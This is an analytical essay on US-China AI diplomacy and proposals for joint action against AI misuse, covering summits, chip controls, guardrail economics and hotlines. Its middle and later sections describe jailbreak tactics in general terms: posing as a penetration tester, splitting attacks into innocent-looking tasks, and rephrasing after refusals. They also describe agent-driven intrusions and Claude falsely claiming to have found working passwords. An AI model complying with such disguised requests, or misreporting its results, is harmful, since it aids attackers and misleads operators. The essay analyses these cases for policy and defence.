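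### Testing, "minimum guardrails" and military decisions

Bessent gave his speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, nine days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. In the remarks the newspaper reported, he did not mention non-state actors, although he had made them the purpose of the talks in May.

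There is only thin evidence that the presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, as headlines announced after the Shenzhen meeting on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) traces the phrase to a television interview in which Trump said that both leaders were strongly interested in super intelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He also said, "we didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, attributes the interview to NBC. The same day, the White House's *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026) promoted an interview that Trump gave to Fox News from Shenzhen, so it isn't certain which broadcaster he was talking to.

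The Chinese account does not contain the phrase. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. This is weaker than saying they have agreed to do so. According to Ordoñez's *Trump holds press conference after meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026), Trump took no formal questions in China at the end of the trip, though presidents usually do on foreign visits. Reporters therefore had little chance to ask both governments about the guardrails while the leaders were together.

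"Minimum guardrails" is best read as Trump's description of a friendly conversation. His willingness to say it may still be significant, since he had ruled out any such step before the September summit. But BigGo Finance also reports that on the day of the Shenzhen meeting he said he opposed strong regulations to control super intelligence and would not allow them.

On November 20, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached a more specific agreement, under which a person must take part in "any military decisions that SI makes" and AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". He called this one of the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If Xi did agree, this goes well beyond the Lima statement, whose firm part covered only nuclear weapons.

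What Xi agreed to is unclear because Bessent's own descriptions differ. A rule for any military decision would cover a drone choosing its target, but a rule for major operations might not cover anything smaller than an invasion. The published Chinese wording, that AI should always remain under human control, does not mention the armed forces. A Chinese officer could say that an autonomous drone was under human control because a human had switched it on.

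The governments had also promised another exchange under their new dialogue no later than November, but it is unclear whether it took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the presidents did discuss AI there, but Xinhua's account mentions no separate session. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced one. American officials could perhaps count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange, since the September texts do not specify who has to attend, though it would be a poor substitute for the technical talks China had asked for.

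### What became of the non-state-actor aim

The US and Chinese governments have so far not both published a commitment to keep advanced models from criminals and terrorists. The table shows separately what appears in both sides' accounts and where misuse came up.

| Meeting | AI commitments in both accounts | Where misuse came up |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | To hold government talks | Nowhere |
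| Geneva, May 2024 | None | The American account, which accused China |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over nuclear use; prudence with military AI | Nowhere |
| Busan, October 2025 | None | Nowhere |
| Beijing, May 2026 | None | Bessent's television interview |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Xi's remarks to Trump |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | None found in both | Bessent's later interview, about Chinese models used in cyberattacks |

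Supporters of the original aim could say that other measures still serve it. Companies' pre-release tests often check whether a model would help someone hack a network or build a weapon, so exchanging testing methods could make misuse harder. The incident channel could carry a warning about a terrorist as easily as one about a malfunction. This is a fair point, and good testing would probably do more against criminals than a communiqué condemning them. But it leaves the promised work for later, and an official who wanted to avoid discussing a particular gang could refuse on the grounds that no agreement covered the subject.

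Cooperation against criminals has continued outside the AI talks. In Shenzhen, Xi praised the results of joint work on drugs, online fraud and the return of illegal immigrants, then discussed AI separately. Police handle the fraud cases, arresting suspects and freezing money, and would probably be the first to know if a gang used AI to run its scams. The AI talks may have moved away from non-state actors partly because another part of each government was already dealing with them, although the police have no say over how a company releases its models.

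### Chip controls around the talks

The United States has tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China shortly before or after three of these meetings. The Commerce Department expanded them in October 2023, a month before Woodside. It did so again in December 2024, about two weeks after Lima, and China responded the next day by banning exports of several chipmaking minerals to the United States. On November 16, 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in data centres outside China where Chinese customers can rent computing power.

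Xiao had asked governments to avoid this kind of step just before a meeting. Xi met Trump anyway, and Xinhua's account of the conversation does not mention chips. This suggests that the controls strain the talks but are not enough to stop them, at least while Beijing wants other things from Trump, such as lower tariffs. Washington has also loosened restrictions when it wanted a deal. After Busan, it suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its export controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies.

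But the controls affect what each side thinks the talks are for. In September, before Xi's visit, Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, judged the May meeting partly by whether American chips had reached China. Nothing had been signed, and the chips Washington had licensed were not reaching China. Bessent later blamed China for the lack of chip shipments, saying there were few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy with a licence, because China was trying to build its own. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind.

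In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. In May he had wanted to work with China to keep dangerous models from bad actors. The two positions are compatible, since a country can negotiate with a rival while trying to outpace it, but a Chinese official who heard both could suspect that American proposals on misuse were meant to slow Chinese companies.

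### Progress or a reason to keep meeting

People who follow the talks disagree mainly about how much they are worth when they have produced so little. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists discussed the "uncertain promise" of the channels announced in May. Part of that promise had been fulfilled by late September, when Stan (2026), who had described the May talks as producing nothing, reported the agreement on a channel in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. China's government called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). That description is more about developing the technology than about restraining anyone who misuses it.

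Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, made the best case for patience. He told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management looked like an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". The two governments also agreed at the September summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, which supports his reading. But the AI talks still depend heavily on a few people, with Trump announcing what he and Xi think and Bessent explaining it on television. Such talks can lapse when an administration leaves office, as the Geneva channel did.

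In October, experts at a Brookings discussion were still working on practical steps for the dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The presidents could next adopt any of them at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would be their fourth meeting of 2026. They will also have to deal there with the planned tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires in January.

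## What joint action against AI misuse would require

In August 2026, while American and Chinese officials were still arranging their AI talks, a Chinese developer published Artex, a free program that directs AI agents through the steps of a break-in. The user describes a goal in ordinary words, and the program works with almost any AI model. The developer meant it for security testing, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). By November, both criminals and states were using it. Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (2026) reports that some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

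Attackers used Artex against at least nine South Korean banks. They took personal information on about 67,000 people, according to the FBI alert reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026). CrowdStrike suspects a 26-year-old in Guangdong province who also used Claude Code, a programming tool made by the American company Anthropic, according to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026). If CrowdStrike is right, the case is close to ideal for cooperation. The offender acted for money, the victims were in a third country, and companies in both China and the United States may hold part of the evidence.

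### What criminals already do with AI

Much of the other evidence comes from Anthropic, which investigates misuse of its Claude models. In 2025 it found criminals using Claude Code to extort at least 17 organisations, some in healthcare and the emergency services, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*. Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to write malware or similar tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

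Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more ambitious cases. A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it, broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A lone French-speaking activist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it sees only what people do with its own models. It also markets itself as a careful company, so it has some interest in being seen to catch misuse.

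Government agencies report the same trend. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency blames free attack programs combined with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. But it also found that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, and that the programs gave them no new capability and were easy to detect because they make so many attempts. On December 5 the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) added law enforcement to the targets named in the bureau's November alert.

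AI has clearly made familiar crimes faster and cheaper to commit. It is harder to show that it lets beginners do what only experts could do before.

### How much AI helps a beginner

RAND, an American research organisation, tested this for hacking in a randomised trial with 157 people, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). All participants attempted three simulated attacks, and half were given AI tools. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. AI helped novices most with the first questions, so it may have mainly given them enough confidence and basic knowledge to keep going.

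The results for biology depend on whether people worked at a computer or in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' guardrails. However, the study had only 57 participants. The UK's AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

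Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Of the 77 with AI, 4 completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, and the researchers estimate that AI raises the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4. The plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it. Both groups called YouTube their most helpful resource.

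All of these trials used models from 2025, and today's are much better. In February 2026 the UK institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could reliably complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, task length would have grown about tenfold since August 2025, when the newest models in RAND's trial came out. No comparable estimate exists for laboratory work, where poor manual skill matters as much as bad advice.

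None of these studies shows that a novice with AI could make and use a biological weapon. This complicates the proposal, because American and Chinese interests overlap most on engineered pathogens, where the evidence of misuse is weakest. The evidence is strongest for cybercrime.

### Common guardrails and the weakest link

Chan first proposes shared guidelines on which cyber, chemical and biological requests every model should refuse, to keep people who are refused by one model from switching to another with weaker safeguards.

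Jack Hirshleifer's *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) describes this kind of problem using an imaginary island where each landowner builds the sea wall along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so everyone is only as protected as that stretch allows. Similarly, if attackers can choose freely between American and Chinese AI models, the level of protection is the lower of the two countries' refusal rates for harmful requests.

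The table uses invented refusal rates to show how many of 1,000 harmful requests would succeed. In the last column, 300 of the requests come from people who can use only American models.

| American models refuse | Chinese models refuse | Successes if everyone can choose | Successes if 300 requests can go only to American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 400 | 295 |
| 99% | 60% | 400 | 283 |
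| 95% | 80% | 200 | 155 |
| 95% | 95% | 50 | 50 |

When everyone can choose, raising the American rate from 95% to 99% achieves nothing, because attackers were already using Chinese models. When 300 requests can go only to American models, the American increase prevents 12 successes, while raising the Chinese rate from 60% to 80% prevents 140. An American official who believed these numbers would rather pay for better Chinese guardrails than for better American ones. If American models were the weaker ones, a Chinese official would likewise rather pay for better American guardrails.

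The extra American effort is less wasteful when American models are more capable, because an attacker who needs the best model available can't get the same help from a weaker one with looser guardrails. Strict American guardrails then delay the attacker until a less guarded model catches up. That may not take long. Xiao describes the shock in Silicon Valley at how close Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had come to the best American models.

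Hirshleifer argued that people are less tempted to leave the work to others when protection depends on the weakest contribution, because anyone who contributes too little also leaves themselves less protected. A Chinese government that let its models help hackers would likewise expose Chinese banks to attack. But this argument assumes that nobody profits from weak safeguards. Security testers legitimately want a model that will attack a network when asked, and a company that refuses them may lose their business to a competitor that doesn't.

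Refusal rates also overstate protection, because attackers can rephrase a request. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company closes the account after three attempts, the chance is 14%. In RAND's trial, half of the people with access to AI met refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The refusals slowed them down but didn't necessarily stop them. Useful guidelines would therefore have to cover monitoring and account closures as well as the model's answers.

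### How American and Chinese models compare

The evidence suggests that Chinese models have weaker guardrails on average. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of models from DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past guardrails, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The Commerce Department had a stake in the results, since it also runs the chip controls on China and promotes American AI. All the companies have released newer models since.

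Later evidence supports the same conclusion. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites a 2026 evaluation in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests about biological weapons less reliably than American models did. When the FBI examined copies of Artex that attackers controlled, it found mostly Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models. Greig quotes the bureau as attributing their popularity partly to low cost and a "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing". Penetration testing means breaking into a network with the owner's permission, and a model usually can't tell whether the owner has agreed.

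Safeguards on American models also fail. The novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues got their sensitive biology information mainly from American models, and criminals have used Claude in many of the cases above. A Chinese negotiator could fairly insist that guidelines bind both sides.

### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can fix a flaw in its safeguards for every user at once. If it publishes the model's weights (its trained parameters), the only safeguard that goes with them is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Users can run the model without the company's filters and retrain it until it stops refusing, and the company can't fix the copies they have downloaded.

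Artex shows that withdrawing software does little to stop its spread. The developer removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub in October. By November, the FBI had found copies, modified versions and a commercial edition still in circulation, and researchers had counted more than 1,600 exposed control panels. People can likewise keep sharing a model's weights after its developer withdraws them.

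Guidelines for open-weight models would therefore have to take effect before release. Developers could run an agreed test, try to remove the model's refusals, and withhold the model if it became dangerous without them. The two governments would need to agree on what counts as dangerous. Much of the burden would fall on Chinese companies because they rely more on open release.

Keeping a model on a company's servers also gives only limited protection against misuse. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a phone surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. The finished platform ran on other models stored in Mali, so the ban did not affect it.

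### Sharing information on malicious users

Chan's second proposal is to exchange information about people who try to misuse AI. In his January essay for Brookings, he suggests sending descriptions of the activity, sample prompts and outputs, patterns of behaviour, likely aims, and "the possible individuals or groups involved". In the May interview by Hass and Chan, "categories of threat actors" replaced the individuals. This small change removes the information that is most useful to police and also most dangerous.

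A typical warning might describe a user who claimed to be a security tester, split an attack on hospital records into innocent-looking tasks and sent them from certain internet addresses. A Chinese company could then check whether anyone had done the same with its models. In the South Korean case, Anthropic could have had records of the suspect's requests to Claude, and a Chinese company might have had records of any work done with its model. Investigators would have needed both sets of records to reconstruct the crime.

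But a warning also reveals a lot about the company that sends it. A prompt that worked shows how to get past the guardrails, and the model's answer shows what it can do. The date of a ban shows how long the company took to detect the misuse. State hackers in the receiving country would find all of this useful, especially if they use the same model.

The companies also suspect each other of theft and sabotage. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). A laboratory can copy some of a rival model's abilities by training its own model on large numbers of the rival's answers. A few dozen examples of misuse would be of little use for such copying, but Anthropic's lawyers might still object to sending them. On the Chinese side, Xiao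 notes that a national database reported a back door in Claude, after which Alibaba banned its staff from using it.

A list of malicious users could also include innocent parties, such as a hospital whose API key was stolen. An API key is a secret code that identifies a customer's program to an AI company, and criminals steal these keys in large numbers. Anthropic found that thieves use them partly as cover, since the activity then appears to come from the key's owner.

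The worst danger is that a government would use the exchange to find its critics. Anthropic disrupted operations in which Chinese police and state security units used Claude to monitor petitioners, dissidents and activists abroad. One local security bureau asked for the meeting point, route and end of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. The bureau described Uyghur advocacy in its reports as close to terrorism. If such a bureau received a list of people suspected of using AI to plan extremism, the list might include some of the people it was already targeting. The bureau could also name a dissident to the Americans as a terrorism suspect and ask for that person's AI conversations.

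The two governments could reduce these risks by keeping names out of the technical exchange. Police would request names separately through the existing legal assistance agreement, which allows refusal in political cases. This would be slow, but it would give a judge or official a chance to notice when someone accused of terrorism had only organised a protest march.

Some information can be shared without any agreement. The FBI's December notice, which lists dozens of internet addresses that attackers had used, is public, so Chinese police can read it. In *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (Castro, 2025), Castro, of an American technology think tank, proposes that researchers also record cases in which an AI system produced malicious code, compare them across borders, and probe models together under strict protection for intellectual property. Castro does not think this requires trust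 or shared rules, though companies would need some trust that the protection worked.

### A hotline for an attack in disguise

Chan's third proposal is a hotline for when an attack on one country seems to come from the other. AI makes this confusion more likely. Investigators used to treat sophistication as a sign that a state was behind an attack, but Anthropic has found that it no longer reliably shows who is responsible. A gang can also rent servers in the country it wants to frame.

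Suppose a criminal gang in a third country shuts down part of the Texas power grid. It uses Artex with a Chinese model and sends its commands through a server in Shanghai. American investigators see a Chinese tool and a Chinese IP address, and they remember that Chinese hackers have been inside American infrastructure before, so some officials in Washington want to retaliate that night.

The American duty officer calls Beijing and gives the server's address, the times of the commands and a digital fingerprint of the malware. The Chinese officer asks the hosting company to preserve its records and disconnect the server. The officer must also ask the army, the Ministry of State Security and perhaps provincial bureaus whether the operation is theirs. Beijing then replies that it wasn't responsible and, ideally, says who rented the server.

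The denial alone is very weak evidence of innocence, because a guilty government would also deny responsibility. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that American officials see a 50% chance that the Chinese government is responsible. They expect an innocent government always to deny responsibility and a guilty one to do so 95% of the time. The denial should lower their estimate only to about 49%.

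Useful help would change their minds much more. Suppose an innocent government would disconnect the server and hand over its records within hours in 60% of cases, and a guilty one in 10%. If Beijing does so, the estimated probability that it is guilty drops from 50% to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.30), or about 14%. If it doesn't, the probability rises to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.20), or about 69%. An innocent but slow Chinese bureaucracy could therefore look guilty. The two governments would do well to agree on what help each can realistically provide overnight before they open a hotline.

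Someone must also answer the line. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon that Washington said was spying, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Xiao suggests starting modestly, with named contact points in the relevant agencies. Xiao also notes that governments have the authority to manage a crisis, but companies and universities have much of the expertise. The American officer in the example would probably need an AI company's engineers on the line to explain what the agents had done.

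Some Artex users need less than three hours to break in, so a phone call would probably come too late to stop them. Its main purpose would be to prevent mistaken retaliation, which is still a strong reason to have one. The two countries wouldn't have to define terrorism or share any users' names, but the Chinese officer would have to find out what China's own hackers are doing and be allowed to tell the truth about it.

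### When the state uses the same tools

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a group it considered Chinese and state-sponsored had used Claude Code for espionage against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers got into a few of them. They broke the work into small tasks and told Claude they were testing security for a legitimate firm. AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* describes agents that found weaknesses, moved through networks and analysed what they had taken. Claude also made things up, sometimes claiming to have found passwords that didn't work.

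China denied involvement. Anthropic had expressed high confidence in its attribution but published little technical evidence that outsiders could check, which made the denial easy. The episode also shows why Chan's information exchange would be difficult. Under it, Anthropic or the US government might have reported these users to Beijing. If the attribution was correct, the hackers' employer would then have learned how they had been detected.

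The Chinese Foreign Ministry's answer about the attacks on South Korean banks was equally unhelpful, although CrowdStrike suspected an individual in that case. On October 8, a reporter asked about claims that "Chinese institutions" had used AI in the attacks. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said she did not know the details. She added that China opposed hacking and was even more opposed to spreading false information for political purposes, according to Eastmoney's *美公司指控中国机构用AI攻击韩国金融机构 外交部回应* (2026). She also called for more international cooperation and new rules, but did not offer to look for the 26-year-old suspect. Because the question attributed a possible robbery by one person to Chinese institutions, she responded to it as an accusation against China.

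Some cases may not fit either category. Anthropic traced one espionage operation to a group probably based in Changsha, in central China. Two of its members were undergraduates, and one was being interviewed for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group's AI agents scouted foreign governments and collected material of interest to Chinese intelligence, but the operators concentrated their hands-on intrusions on victims inside China. Chinese police could treat them as criminals who had stolen from Chinese companies, while another agency might see them as promising recruits.

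Criminals and state hackers now use much the same methods. Anthropic found that the approach from its November 2025 case had spread to every kind of attacker it investigated. Microsoft says Chinese state-backed hackers used Artex, a free program, against the software company ConnectWise, so they may have used the same program as the suspected bank thief in Guangdong.

Unlike an information exchange or a hotline, common guardrails on AI models could restrain some state hacking as a side effect. Guardrails that block attacks on hospitals would block them for criminals, contractors and government officers alike. Intelligence agencies in both countries may therefore quietly prefer weak guardrails. The agencies could also run their own unguarded models, so the restraint would fall mostly on contractors and proxies who use commercial models.

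### What each country can do by itself

China has already taken several steps without an agreement with the United States. In September 2025 a national standards committee published version 2.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*. It warns that extremists and terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and that criminals could turn open-source models into malicious ones. Chan's worries are largely the same. But the framework is guidance, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

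China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023. Companies that offer AI services to the public must pass security assessments, and the rules focus heavily on political content. They apply to services offered inside China, so they do little to stop a hacker in another country who downloads a Chinese model. MacCarthy and Schonander note that Beijing has since added rules for human-like AI and for a popular open-source AI agent. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to prevent malicious use of AI. The conference where he spoke also backed cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists and transnational criminals, according to Xiao.

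These steps make parallel action by the two governments more plausible. Each would set rules for its own companies, and they would compare results without signing a treaty. Qi suggested in the Brookings essays starting with guardrails for chemical and biological outputs, a few technical exchanges and joint discussions of hypothetical cases. This approach avoids a negotiation over acceptable uses of AI, which the political scientist Zhiqun Zhu calls "a tall order" in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026). It also leaves no joint programme for either government to suspend during the next crisis over Taiwan.

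Either government could relax its rules whenever its companies complained, with or without a treaty, but the weakest-link problem gives each side some reason to keep them in place. China's own companies were among the victims of the Changsha group, and the United States would benefit from better Chinese guardrails even if Beijing adopted them purely to protect Chinese banks.

Parallel guardrails would also be easier to check than most promises about AI. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so American testers could download them, send each one a thousand harmful requests and count the refusals, all without asking permission. Chinese testers would have more trouble because the leading American models stay on company servers and some, such as Anthropic's Claude, are not sold in China. American companies could solve this by letting a laboratory in a third country run the same test on both countries'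 models.
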